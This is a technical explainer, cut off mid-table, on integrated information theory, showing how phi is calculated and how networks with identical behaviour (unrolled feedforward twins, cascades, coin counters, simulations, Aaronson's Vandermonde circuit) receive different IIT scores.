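# Functionally equivalent networks that integrated information theory classes differently

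## What integrated information theory measures, and why feedforward networks score zero

Two networks can respond identically to every behavioural test and still differ in how their parts connect. Integrated information theory (IIT) can class one as conscious and the other as not.

IIT is a theory of what consciousness is and which physical systems have it. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004, and he and his colleagues have since revised its mathematics several times. Its central quantity is integrated information, usually written as the Greek letter phi. Phi measures how much of a system's power over its own past and future states disappears when one cuts the system along its weakest division. According to the theory, a system whose phi is zero has no experience, however cleverly it behaves. The theory identifies consciousness with integrated information. The Internet Encyclopedia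 of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* says that consciousness belongs to the systems that have it in the same basic way that mass belongs to certain particles.

The networks are sets of simple units, such as neurons or logic gates (circuits that switch on or off by a fixed rule about their inputs). At each step, every unit is set to on or off depending on the units connected to it. In a recurrent network, the connections form loops, so a unit can affect its own later state through others. In a feedforward network, signals travel in only one direction. The pathway from the retina into the brain is close to feedforward, though *Non-Separability of Physical Systems as a Foundation of Consciousness* notes that the retina receives a little feedback.

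A network's input-output function is the rule that gives its outputs for every sequence of inputs, whatever happens inside. Sequences matter because a network with loops can retain traces of earlier inputs. A feedforward network can do the same for a limited time if it has chains of units long enough to pass old signals along. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, used such chains to match the behaviour of a recurrent network over at least four time steps. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs during those steps could not tell the two networks apart.

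Functionalism is the view that a system is conscious because of the functions it performs, regardless of what carries them out. Causal structure theories, such as IIT, hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts act on one another, not only on what the system does. IIT classifies the two networks differently, whereas a functionalist who considers only the input-output function must classify them the same way.

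### From experience to physical requirements

IIT is an attempt to work out, starting from experience, what a physical system would have to be like to account for it. Most theories of consciousness start instead from the brain or from behaviour. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, published in a journal in 2023. They begin with the fact that experience exists, then list five properties they take to be true of every conceivable experience.

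A woman wakes and sees a white wall, a bed and her own body. Her experience exists for her, not merely for an onlooker. It is specific, because she sees this particular scene, with its white wall. It is unified, because she does not see the left half separately from the right. It is definite, because it includes the scene in front of her and leaves out the wall behind her head. It has structure, because the body is on the bed and the bed is in the room. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, illustrate unity by noting that seeing the word "HONEYMOON" in the middle of a page is different from seeing "HONEY" on the left plus "MOON" on the right.

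Each property then becomes a requirement on a physical system. The bridge is a principle about existence, that to exist physically is to be able to affect things and be affected by them. So a conscious system must:

- have causes and effects within itself (experience exists for itself);
- select one particular past state and one particular future state as its cause and effect (experience is specific);
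- do so as a whole that does not reduce to separate parts (experience is unified);
- consist of one set of units, no more and no fewer (experience is definite);
- contain subsets of units with their own causes and effects, which overlap with one another (experience has structure).

Albantakis and colleagues call this an inference to a good explanation, not a deduction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why it could not be a deduction. Epiphenomenalists accept that conscious states exist but deny that those states cause anything, so the step from existence to causal power needs an extra premise. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), who are broadly sympathetic, add in *Integrated information theory* that the definiteness of experience is not obvious from introspection, though they find it reasonable to assume. It is also disputed whether the five requirements single out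 one formula for phi.

### How to compute phi

The formula is easiest to understand when applied to a tiny system. Oizumi and colleagues describe a light detector with two units, which they call a minimally conscious photodiode. Unit D detects light, and unit P acts as a memory by copying D. D turns on when it receives at least two of three possible signals, two of which come from the light and one from P. If one light signal stays on and the other stays off, D turns on exactly when P is on, so the two units copy each other.

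The calculation in the 2023 version starts with a set of units in their current state, here D and P with, say, D on and P off. Everything outside the set is held fixed as background. The calculation then requires a complete table of what the set would do from each of its possible states. To build the table, one must put the units into each state and record what follows, because observing the system's ordinary behavior could miss states that it never visits.

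Next comes the question of how far the present state constrains the past and the future. If D is on and P is off now, then D will be off and P on at the next step, with certainty. Without knowledge of the present state, the chance of that outcome is one in four. The formula for the effect side is

$$ii_e = p(\bar{s}\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(\bar{s}\mid s)}{p(\bar{s})}$$

where $s$ is the present state, $\bar{s}$ a possible next state, and $p(\bar{s})$ the chance of $\bar{s}$ averaged over all present states. Here it gives $1 \times \log_2 4 = 2$. The unit is the "ibit", for intrinsic bit. The factor in front of the logarithm penalises systems that spread their influence over many outcomes: if the present state only raised the probability of some outcome from a quarter to a half, the result would be half an ibit and not a whole one. The calculation for the past runs in parallel, and also gives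 2, since only one earlier state could have led to this one. Where several outcomes are possible, the system's effect is whichever state scores highest, and likewise its cause.

So the photodiode has power over itself. The remaining question is how much of that power belongs to the whole, and for this one cuts. To cut a connection is to replace its signal with random noise. In the 2023 version one divides the set into two or more parts, and each part loses its inputs from the rest, its outputs to the rest, or both. The loss on the effect side is

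$$\varphi_e = p(s'\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s)}{p^{\theta}(s'\mid s)}$$

where $s'$ is the effect state already selected and $p^{\theta}$ is its probability after the cut $\theta$. A matching formula gives the loss on the cause side, and the smaller of the two losses counts, on the ground that a system has to have both causes and effects as a whole. One goes through every permitted cut and looks for the weakest.

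Finding the weakest cut requires adjusting for size. Cutting one unit off a large system usually causes a smaller loss than cutting the system in half, because one unit can share only so much with the rest. *Measuring Integrated Information* explains the usual remedy, which is to divide each loss by a factor that reflects the size of the cut, pick the cut with the smallest result, and report that cut's undivided loss. The 2023 version of the theory divides by the number of connections that the cut could affect.

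In the photodiode, cutting the connection from P to D makes D's two possible next states equally likely. The probability of the selected effect falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 1 ibit. Cutting both connections lowers the probability to 1/4, a loss of 2 ibits. Each cut loses 1 ibit per possible connection, so they tie. The tie goes to the cut with the larger total loss, which makes the photodiode's phi 2 ibits.

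### Why a one-way cut costs a feedforward network nothing

Oizumi and colleagues compare the first photodiode with a second, which also has a detector D and an output O, but whose O only copies D and sends nothing back. The pair still has some power over itself, since D's present state determines O's next state, which counts as 1 ibit on the effect side. Cutting from O to D means replacing O's signal to D with noise, but O sends D no signal, so the cut changes no probabilities. The loss is zero, the smallest loss possible, so phi is zero.

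The argument works for a feedforward network of any size. Since there are no loops, one can arrange the units in an order in which every connection runs forwards. Split the order anywhere into an earlier group E and a later group L. Nothing runs from L to E. Make the one-way cut that replaces every signal from L to E with noise, and look at what happens to each unit:

- For a unit in E, the cut replaces its next-state probability with an average over all the states that L could be in. That probability never depended on L, so the average is the same number as before.
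- A unit in L keeps all its inputs, so its probability does not change either.

The probability of every next state is therefore the same with the cut as without it, so the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The cause side uses a fraction of the same form and comes to zero for the same reason. No other cut can count as negative, because the journal text of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* sets negative values to zero. The value for the weakest cut is therefore zero, whatever the units compute and however many there are.

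This proof applies whenever one group of units sends nothing back to the rest, even if the network contains loops. Phi is thus zero for any set that is not strongly connected, meaning that some unit in it cannot reach some other by following the connections. A looped core and a one-way output stage attached to it score zero together, while the core alone may score well above zero. A feedforward network contains no such core, because every subset of a loopless network is also loopless.

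The remaining case is a single unit, which cannot be divided. The 2014 version of the theory excludes single units as candidates. Later versions admit them, and *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* counts all the information that a single unit specifies about itself as integrated. But a unit in a feedforward network has no connection to itself, so when everything around it is held fixed, its next state does not depend on its present state. The 2023 formula therefore gives zero again.

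The proof depends on the decision to allow one-way cuts. *System Integrated Information* justifies them on the grounds that each part of a system must both affect the rest and be affected by it; otherwise the part does not belong to the whole. Oizumi and colleagues give the example of an employee who types up the recordings of a company's board meetings. The board affects him, but if he has no way to respond, he is not a member of the board. The analogy works well for membership, but it is less clear that it captures the unity of seeing "HONEYMOON" as one word. A critic could grant that experience is unified and still ask why a one-way chain cannot unify it.

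Under IIT, a conscious system must contain a loop of connections, but no signal has to travel around it. Oizumi and colleagues give the example of four units in a ring, all of them off, which the theory still counts as conscious because each unit would respond if its neighbour changed. This separates IIT from theories that tie consciousness to feedback signalling that actually occurs. IIT also classifies a system by its physical units and their physical connections, so a diagram of a network that a program simulates does not settle whether the system running the program is conscious. Tononi and Koch accordingly hold that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing.

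A feedforward network's score of zero is also unusually easy to establish, because it follows from the wiring alone. A full analysis, by contrast, is feasible only for idealised systems of a few units, according to Albantakis and colleagues, because the number of subsets and cuts grows so quickly. Barrett and colleagues say that nobody has computed the theory's main measure for any real physical system.

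### Complexes and exclusion

Most networks contain many overlapping sets of units with positive phi. IIT requires experience to be definite, so it holds that among overlapping sets, only the one with the highest phi is conscious. This rule is called exclusion, and the conscious set is called a complex.

Albantakis and colleagues analyze a network of three units, A, B and C. All three together have a phi of 0.13 ibits, A alone has 0.06, and A and B together have 0.17. Because no overlapping set has a higher phi than A and B, they are the complex. Under the theory, the three-unit whole is integrated but not conscious, and A by itself is not conscious either. To find any further complexes, one sets A and B aside and repeats the search among the remaining units.

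The rule can break up networks that look like a single thing from outside. In one example from the same paper, six units form three tightly linked pairs, with weak links between the pairs. Each pair is a complex, but the six together are not. The authors suggest that something similar may explain why the cerebellum contributes nothing to consciousness, even though it has several times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex. They base this on the cerebellum's highly modular wiring and did not calculate it.

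Exclusion applies to scale as well. The units could be molecules, neurons or whole brain regions, and a time step could last a microsecond or a second. The theory uses whichever description gives the highest phi. In small examples the authors stipulate the units and the time step, so every number they report depends on the assumption that this scale is the right one.

### Three versions of the measure

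The proof that feedforward networks score zero holds for the 2014 and 2023 versions of the theory, but not for the 2008 version. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, reported that feedforward networks can generate high phi, though inefficiently. Their measure covered only causes. As *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* restates it, the measure compares what the present state of the whole implies about the previous state with what the present states of the parts imply, each taken alone. In the one-way photodiode, D's previous state can be inferred from O's present state, but not from D alone, or from O once D is replaced by noise. The difference is one bit, so the photodiode has positive phi under the 2008 version, although it scores zero under the current one.

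The 2014 version considered effects as well as causes and introduced the one-way cut. It also began to measure how a cut changes the system's concepts, which are groups of units that each have an irreducible cause and effect of their own. Oizumi and colleagues list every concept before and after the cut, then measure the difference between the two lists with the earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability as if it were earth.

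The 2014 version of the theory used one number both to identify the complex and to give the quantity of consciousness. The 2023 version uses two. System phi (φs) is the loss at the weakest cut, as computed above, and determines which set of units is a complex. Structure Phi (Φ) represents the quantity of consciousness. It is the sum of the integrated information in all the causes and effects that the complex specifies (now called distinctions) and in the overlaps among them (called relations).

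| | 2008 (IIT 2.0) | 2014 (IIT 3.0) | 2023 (IIT 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a cut severs | All connections between the parts | Connections from one part to the rest, in one direction | Each part's inputs, outputs or both |
| How a cut is scored | Information about the previous state that the whole has and the separate parts lack | Earth mover's distance between the concepts before and after the cut | Fall in the probability of the system's own cause or effect state, whichever loss is smaller |
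| Number reported | φ, in bits | Φ^Max | System phi (φs) and structure Phi (Φ), in ibits |
| Two units that copy each other | 2 | 1 | φs = 2 |
| One unit that copies another, with nothing back | 1 | 0 | φs = 0 |

The versions disagree even on two units, so their values are hardly comparable. The two quantities in the 2023 version can also differ greatly. Albantakis and colleagues computed both for a ring of six units, each of which copies the one before it with a little noise. System phi was 1.74 ibits and structure Phi was 7.65 ibits. A denser lattice of six units with varied connections, which is also a single complex, had a structure Phi of 6,747 ibits, because its units combine into 24 distinctions with more than 600,000 relations among them. Barrett and colleagues warn against treating even structure Phi as a simple scale of consciousness, and would replace it with several measures.

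## Building networks with the same behaviour and different integrated information

Unfolding a recurrent network means replacing it with a feedforward network that has the same input-output function over a chosen number of steps. The replacement is the original's feedforward twin, and its phi is zero by the proof above. Both sides in the debate accept that such twins exist. Albantakis and colleagues grant that a feedforward system can perform any behaviour that a conscious recurrent system performs, and Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) start their case against IIT from the same fact in *The Unfolding Argument*. Constructions vary in how much of the original they keep. Some reproduce only its outputs at one moment, while others go through matching internal states and use no more units than the original.

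### Unrolling a network in time

The simplest way to build a twin is to unroll the network in time. If the original has n units that all update together, the twin has a row of n units for the starting state and another row for each step it has to match. Each unit in the later rows follows the same rule as its counterpart in the original but reads its inputs from the row before, so signals only travel forward.

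In one condition, the photodiode's two units, D and P, copy each other. If D starts on and P off, they swap states at every step. Unrolling the photodiode over three steps gives a network of eight units, arranged in four rows of one D and one P. D1 copies P0, P1 copies D0, D2 copies P1, and so on to the last row. Each later D also needs its own connections from the light, since the light may change between steps. At step 2, the pair in row 2 is in the same state as the original photodiode. Under the 2023 version of IIT, the photodiode has a phi of 2 ibits and the eight-unit network has a phi of zero.

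In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove the general result. Their networks may be noisy. Given the network's previous state, each unit turns on with some probability, independently of the others. For any such network of n units and any number of steps T, they build a loop-free network of n(T + 1) units whose last row has exactly the same probabilities at step T as the original. Row 1 has the right probabilities at step 1 because its units apply the original rules to the original starting state. Each later row applies the same rules to the row before it, so it has the right probabilities at its own step. Since the new network has no loops, its phi is zero.

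The twin needs roughly n times T units to match a network of n units over T time steps. If the original has a thousand units and updates every millisecond, its twin needs about 60 million units to match one minute of activity and about 3.6 billion to match an hour.

The match is also guaranteed only up to step T. If row 0 stays in the starting state, the last row keeps working after that, but it holds the state the original would have had if it had started only T steps earlier. The two networks still match if the original's state no longer depends on anything that happened before then. They don't always match, though. A single unit that feeds its state back to itself can keep an alarm on forever after one press, while the unrolled network sounds the alarm for T steps and then stops.

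Every loop-free design has this limit. If the longest chain of connections from the input to the output has L links, the output cannot depend on input from more than L steps ago. So for any finite period, some loop-free network matches the alarm exactly, but none matches it for unlimited time. A critic of IIT can reply that every experiment ends, and that with enough units T can exceed the longest experiment anyone will run, or a human lifetime.

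Both camps also agree that loops save hardware, but they draw different conclusions from this. Doerig and colleagues argue that brains are recurrent because they have to fit inside a skull and run on limited energy, and that high phi may go along with wakefulness in humans for this reason alone. They add that loops do not always save resources, since feedforward networks recognise images more efficiently than recurrent ones. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, reports simulations of small artificial agents whose wiring evolves. Integrated information rose over the generations when the agents faced biological constraints and a sufficiently complex environment. She takes this to explain, within IIT, why consciousness and intelligence go together in animals even though they can in principle occur separately.

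### Why an approximation theorem gives less

Doerig and colleagues argue mainly from universal approximation theorems, which state that a large enough network of a given type can approximate any function in a very broad class as closely as one likes. One theorem covers feedforward networks and another covers recurrent ones. Doerig and colleagues conclude that for any recurrent network, infinitely many feedforward networks do the same thing.

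These theorems provide less than unrolling does. The match is approximate, though the error can be made as small as one chooses. The theorems guarantee that suitable connection strengths exist but do not give their values, whereas unrolling copies them from the original. The feedforward theorem also applies to functions with a fixed number of inputs, so a sequence has to be entered as one long list, whose length the builder again fixes in advance. A network that approximates the original's answers need not resemble it internally, while an unrolled network has a counterpart for every unit of the original at every step.

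The difference matters for Doerig and colleagues' practical example. One team trained a feedforward network to play Atari video games at a superhuman level, and another team later did the same with a recurrent network. Doerig and colleagues call the two systems empirically identical "to a close approximation". But two players with similar scores can make different moves, and the input-output function includes every move. The Atari networks show that both types of wiring can master the same hard task, but building two systems that no test of behaviour could tell apart requires the exact construction.

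Doerig and colleagues also add integrated information to a network without changing what it computes. They begin with a feedforward network and insert a recurrent device with a very high phi between two layers. The device scrambles the signal by a rule that never gives two different signals the same result, so a further feedforward stage can undo the scrambling. The remaining layers then receive the signal they would have received anyway. The added stages take some steps, so the answer arrives later.

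The enlarged network taken as one system still has zero phi, like any looped core with a one-way output stage, so Doerig and colleagues are imprecise when they say that it has exactly the phi of the inserted device. The device by itself is the complex, so according to IIT something inside the network is conscious. What the device experiences need not have any connection to what the network reports. Doerig and colleagues describe a network that reports seeing a cat, while the recurrent device inside it has the structure that IIT would identify with the smell of ham. Nobody knows what that structure is, so the ham is only an illustration, but the construction does not depend on which experience is chosen.

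### A pair of four-unit networks

The exact construction of He and colleagues makes the twin larger than the original. They also give a pair of four-unit networks whose matching behaviour one can check by hand.

In their recurrent network, each of the four units computes the parity of the other three, turning on if an odd number of them are on. The units are noisy, and their probabilities of computing the parity correctly, called reliabilities, are fixed at 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The input is the state the experimenter sets unit 1 to, and the output is that unit's state two steps later.

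Parity becomes multiplication if one writes "off" as +1 and "on" as −1, because a product of such numbers is −1 exactly when an odd number of them are −1. Let $S_i(t)$ be the state of unit i at step t. Let $Z_i(t)$ be +1 if the unit computed correctly and −1 if it made an error. Then the output is

$$S_1(2) = Z_1(2)\,S_2(1)\,S_3(1)\,S_4(1)$$

and each of the three states on the right is itself a product from one step earlier. Unit 2 multiplied the starting states of units 1, 3 and 4, unit 3 those of 1, 2 and 4, and unit 4 those of 1, 2 and 3. When one multiplies the three together, the starting state of unit 1 appears three times and each of the others twice. Any of these numbers multiplied by itself gives 1, so the pairs cancel:

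$$S_1(2) = Z_1(2)\,Z_2(1)\,Z_3(1)\,Z_4(1)\,S_1(0)$$

The output is thus the input multiplied by four independent error terms, regardless of the other units' initial states. The error term of a unit with reliability p averages 2p − 1, which gives 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70 for the four units. The product of these averages is 0.155, so the output equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 0.578.

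The feedforward network is a chain. Its first unit is a fair coin with no inputs, and each later unit copies the one before it with a reliability of about 0.697. The error term of such a copier averages 0.394. The input is again unit 1, and the output is unit 3 two steps later. The product of the error terms for the two links between them averages 0.394 squared, or 0.155, so the output again equals the input with probability 0.578 from each of the 16 possible starting states. Trials that set the input and read the output at this delay cannot tell the two networks apart, however many are run.

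The chain has a phi of zero. He and colleagues compute a phi of 0.28 ibits for the recurrent network, using the rules of the 2023 version. The network specifies an effect state whose probability is the chance that all four units compute correctly, which is 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.83 × 0.85, or 0.44. If noise replaces even one of a unit's inputs, the unit can no longer compute the parity, and its chance of being right falls to 0.5. The loss is smallest for the least reliable unit, whose chance falls from 0.78, and it equals 0.44 × log₂(0.78/0.5), or 0.28. Cutting one of that unit's inputs would cause the same loss as cutting all three, but the adjustment for size makes the cut through all three count as the weakest.

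The two networks match at a delay of two steps, but not at the other delays that He and colleagues compare. After one step, unit 1 of the recurrent network depends on the other three units and not on its own starting state, while unit 2 of the chain follows the input. From some starting states, the chance that the output is on differs by 0.477 between the two networks. After three steps, the largest difference is 0.074 if the fourth unit of the chain is read as the output. An experimenter who varied the delay would find the difference quickly. The four-unit pair shows that a particular kind of experiment can completely fail to detect differences in phi. Matching the recurrent network at every step up to some limit requires the unrolled twin, which has 12 units for two steps.

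An experimenter who can record individual units can tell the two networks apart without changing the delay. Suppose she records unit 2 one step after setting the starting state. In the chain, unit 2 tends to copy unit 1, while in the recurrent network it computes the parity of units 1, 3 and 4. If units 3 and 4 start in the same state, they cancel, and unit 2 tends to follow unit 1 in both networks. If they start in different states, unit 2 in the recurrent network tends to take the opposite state from unit 1. He and colleagues assume that the recording device misreads a result 10 per cent of the time and that the recurrent network is the one actually present. On average, recording unit 2 alone then gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. Such a recording shows how the network is wired, but not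 whether the wiring matters for experience.

Choosing between two known candidates is also much easier than measuring phi. He and colleagues consider four parity units again, with three of them recorded and one hidden. The recorded units each have a reliability of about 0.82. A unit's reliability affects only its own next state, so recording the other three after one step gives no information about how reliable the hidden unit is. Because phi depends on that reliability, the same one-step data fit values of phi anywhere from 0 to 1.13 ibits, though the top of the range comes from a sudden jump in phi where all four reliabilities coincide. However many trials of this kind one runs, any valid 95 per cent interval for phi must be at least 1.02 ibits wide on average. A later recording does help, as does a single intervention on the hidden unit. So networks can have the same outward behaviour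 and agree in most of their recorded inner workings, and still differ in phi.

### Twins of the same size that pass through matching states

Unrolled networks are much larger than the recurrent networks they match, so a defender of IIT might suspect that phi reflects a real difference in efficiency. In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Hanson and Walker (2019) looked for pairs of networks with the same size and function but different phi. The "zombies" of the title are philosophers' imaginary beings that behave exactly like conscious ones but experience nothing.

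These constructions preserve the state-transition diagram, which shows which overall state of a system follows which. The diagram covers every overall state, including those the system never reaches in ordinary use, whereas an input-output function covers only what goes in and comes out and may leave most of the internal states untested. If two systems have the same diagram, one can pair each state of one with a state of the other so that the pairing still holds after every step.

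Hanson and Walker start from the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which shows that every finite-state machine has a counterpart built as a cascade, a line of simpler components in which each receives signals only from itself and earlier components. The counterpart may be larger than the original, and several of its states may correspond to one state of the original. Hanson and Walker ask when the states of the two machines can be paired one to one, using the same number of on/off units.

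Their answer uses what they call preserved partitions. A division of the system's states into two halves is preserved if the states in each half all move together into a single half at the next step. One unit can then keep track of which half the system is in without information from any other unit. Each half is next divided into two quarters whose states also move together. A second unit records which of the half's two quarters the system is in, and it needs to read only itself and the first unit. A system of n units has 2ⁿ states, so n rounds of halving give every state its own label. If every round produces a preserved division, the labels define a cascade of n units.

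Hanson and Walker's smallest example has two units, each of which reads both. One is an AND gate, which turns on if both units were on, and the other is an OR gate, which turns on if at least one was. Under the 2014 version of IIT, the pair has positive phi in every state. Of its four overall states, A, B and D each lead back to themselves, and C leads to B. The pair therefore never moves between the halves {A, D} and {B, C}. In the twin, a network with the same behaviour, the first unit is off in A and D, on in B and C, and always copies itself. The second unit has to separate A from D and B from C, and an OR gate that reads both units does this.

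| State | Original (AND unit, OR unit) | Twin (copying unit, OR unit) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off, off | off, off | A |
| B | off, on | on, on | B |
| C | on, off | on, off | B |
| D | on, on | off, on | D |

Hanson and Walker's list of the final blocks does not match the gates they name, so the table follows the gates. The twin's OR unit sends nothing to the copying unit, so phi is zero for the pair.

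Their larger example has three units. Two turn on when their inputs agree, and the third turns on when its inputs differ. Phi is positive in every state for which it can be calculated. In the much simpler twin, one unit flips at every step, another holds its value forever, and the third copies the unit that holds its value. The computation therefore needs hardly any feedback, although the original system uses a lot of it.

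"Feedforward" has a looser meaning here than it did for the unrolled networks, because Hanson and Walker allow a unit to read its own past state. These self-connections provide all of the memory. A network with no loops and no input ends up in the same state wherever it started, so it could not have three separate resting states as the AND/OR pair does. The self-connections also affect how IIT classes the network. The 2014 version excludes single units, so the twin scores zero throughout. Under the 2023 version, a unit that always copies itself halves the uncertainty about its own past and future, which gives 1 ibit by the formula given earlier. The two-unit twin would still score zero as a whole, but its copying unit would count as a tiny complex.

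Only some systems have a twin of this kind. Hanson and Walker know of no way to tell in advance which do, beyond the requirement that the diagram be highly symmetrical, and they say that sufficiently complex systems of eight states cannot run without feedback. A system of two units is enough to show the obstacle. The first unit copies the second, and the second turns on when the two differ and off when they match. If both start off, they stay off. From any other state, the system goes round a cycle of three. Any division of the four states into two halves puts the resting state together with one member of the cycle, and one step later those two are in different halves, so no division is preserved.

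Adding units does not remove the obstacle. The first unit in a cascade of on/off units can only stay constant or alternate, so it repeats after one or two steps. Each further unit can at most double the length of the cycle, so the length is always a power of two and never 3. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem covers the cycle of three because it allows a component with three states of its own, but building that component from on/off units requires a loop among them. Hanson and Walker say that every system with a positive phi allows a feedforward decomposition with a phi of zero. This is too strong for systems of on/off units, unless the behaviour only has to match for a limited number of steps, which unrolling can achieve.

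Where a same-size twin does exist, Hanson and Walker describe the difference between the two systems as a permutation of the labels on their states. This is correct for the diagram, but the labels also specify which physical units are on, so changing the same unit can affect the two systems differently. For example, if both two-unit systems are in state A, where all units are off, and someone switches on the OR unit, the original goes to state B and stays there, while the twin goes to state D and stays there. The systems might also diverge if their connections could change with learning.

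### Three ways to count eight coins

Albantakis and colleagues, who defend the theory, published a set of equivalent systems of their own. They imagine a tollbooth that opens after eight valid coins. Three devices can do the counting, each with three on/off units and one input. Each coin moves a device forward one state in a ring of eight, and without a coin the device stays in the same state. The eighth coin completes the ring and triggers the output. The devices are deterministic and have the same input-output function and state-transition diagram. All three begin the count by going from 000 to 100 to 010, but after that they use different combinations of units to represent the same number of coins.

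The preprint gives these results for the 2023 version, with each device in state 100:

| Device | System phi (ibits) | Structure Phi (ibits) | What the units form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2 | 21.01 | One complex with six distinctions |
| Sparse | 2 | 3.64 | One complex with fewer distinctions and relations |
| Split | 0 | Low in each part | Two small complexes |

The names are only for convenience. In the split device, one unit affects the other two but receives no input from them, so the whole is reducible.

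In a deterministic ring of eight states, the present state fixes the next one, and without knowledge of the present state each outcome has a probability of one in eight. The formula for a system's power over its own future therefore gives log₂ 8, or 3 ibits, for all three devices. Their power over the past is also 3 ibits. These values depend only on the state diagram, so relabelling the states cannot change them. Integration, however, depends on the effect of cutting connections between particular units, and the devices distribute the same 3 ibits among their units differently. A one-way cut destroys none of the 3 ibits in the split device, while the weakest cut destroys 2 ibits in the dense and sparse devices.

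Each earlier pair compared a system that has some integrated information with a feedforward twin that has none. The dense and sparse devices are both single complexes with the same system phi, but their structure Phi differs by a factor of nearly six. According to IIT, both are conscious, and one has a much richer experience than the other, even though they count the same coins through the same sequence of states. The theory therefore allows the presence, amount and character of experience to vary without any difference in behaviour.

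Hanson and Walker's method can also produce a still more segregated coin counter, because eight is a power of two. An ordinary binary counter works. Its lowest digit flips with every coin, the middle digit flips when the lowest was 1, and the highest flips when both of the others were 1. No digit depends on a higher one, so the cycle of eight has a cascade of the same size, unlike the cycle of three.

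### A computer that simulates an integrated system

The coin counters match in their overall states but respond differently when someone changes the state of a single unit. A simulation can preserve even these responses. A computer that simulates a small network stores the state of every unit in memory and updates it by applying that unit's rule. Someone who knows the code can read off the state of the whole simulated network at every simulated step. She can also change the stored state of one unit, and the simulation then goes through the same states as the original network would after the same change. Of all the constructions, this one preserves the most of what the original does.

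In *Dissociating artificial intelligence from artificial consciousness*, Findlay and colleagues (2024) built a toy model of a standard computer, small enough to analyse with IIT, and had it simulate a simple integrated system. Albantakis reports that the computer's cause-effect structure differs fundamentally from that of the system it simulates. She concludes that, under IIT, functionally equivalent systems need not have equivalent experiences.

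The result follows from IIT's rule that only physical units and their physical connections count. In the original network, one unit acts directly on another, so a cut between them cuts a physical connection. In the computer, the stored states of two simulated units may have no direct connection. They affect each other only through the shared hardware that reads the memory and applies the rules, and that hardware is the same whatever network the program describes.

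The demonstration covers a toy computer, and nobody can run the full calculation on a real one, so the wider conclusion assumes that real computers are like the toy in the relevant respects. Albantakis and colleagues do draw that conclusion. They say that a digital computer might in principle emulate every function that conscious humans perform, but that it would do so without experiencing anything, or at least anything that resembles human experience in quantity and quality.

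## Simple circuits with very high integrated information

Unfolding reduces a network's phi to zero without changing its behaviour. Phi can also be very high in circuits that do only very simple computations. *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a system that only multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix. Aaronson calculated that a large enough version would have more integrated information than any plausible upper bound for the human brain. He used his own simplified definition of phi, which is close to the pre-2014 versions. The result partly holds for the 2023 version, but not for the matrix he settled on.

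### Aaronson's formula

Take a system of n units and a fixed rule that computes their next values from their present ones. Divide the units into two parts, A and B. Hold B at its present values, let A take every combination of values with equal probability, and see how widely B's next values vary. The entropy of those next values (the average number of bits needed to record them) is the effective information from A to B:

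$$EI(A\to B)=H(z_B \mid y_A \text{ random},\ y_B=x_B)$$

Here $x$ is the actual present state, $y$ is the state fed into the rule and $z$ is the state that comes out. If nothing in B depends on A, the result is zero. Adding the two directions gives the cost of the cut:

$$\Phi(A,B)=EI(A\to B)+EI(B\to A)$$

Aaronson adjusts for size by dividing the effective information between the two parts of each cut by the number of units in the smaller part. He then finds the cut with the lowest result, and phi is that cut's effective information before the division.

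The formula works forward from the present state, whereas the 2008 measure works back to the previous one. Aaronson found several competing definitions in the literature and argued that his point did not depend much on which one he used.

### Multiplying by a Vandermonde matrix

Each unit holds a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by p. The update rule is x → Vx, where V is the n × n Vandermonde matrix with entry $i^{\,j-1}$ in row i and column j. With four units, the second output is x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + 8x₄. The system treats its inputs as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates that polynomial at the points 1 to n. Reed–Solomon codes, which CD and DVD players use to correct errors, rely on the same mathematics.

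If p is much larger than n, every submatrix of V has full rank, so any group of inputs influences any group of outputs as much as their sizes permit. This property is stronger than reversibility. A system in which every unit copies itself is also reversible, but its phi is zero because no unit depends on any other.

For a cut whose smaller part has k units, k log₂ p bits pass in each direction, for a total of 2k log₂ p. Dividing by k gives 2 log₂ p for every cut, so all cuts tie for the minimum. Before the division, the totals range from 2 log₂ p, when the cut separates one unit, to n log₂ p, when it splits the system in half. Aaronson could find no rule in Tononi's papers for choosing among tied cuts, so phi was undefined.

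He repaired the matrix by keeping only the first n/2 rows and using each of them twice, with n a multiple of four. Four units and p = 11 are enough to show the effect in the new matrix W. Units 1 and 2 both compute x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, and units 3 and 4 both compute x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + 8x₄. Each unit has a value from 0 to 10, which can hold log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits, so the four units can hold 13.8 bits.

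Suppose the cut separates units 1 and 2 from units 3 and 4. If x₁ and x₂ vary at random, the sum x₁ + 2x₂ takes all 11 values equally often. Units 3 and 4 both receive this sum, so they get only 3.46 bits between them. The same happens in the other direction, so 6.9 bits cross the cut in total. A cut that separates units 1 and 3 from units 2 and 4 splits both pairs. Units 2 and 4 now receive x₁ + x₃ and x₁ + 4x₃, which vary independently, so 6.9 bits pass each way.

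| Cut | Original matrix V: cost in bits | V: cost per unit of the smaller part | Doubled rows W: cost in bits | W: cost per unit of the smaller part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit from the other three (four cuts) | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Units 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 | 13.8 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| The other two even splits | 13.8 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 6.9 |

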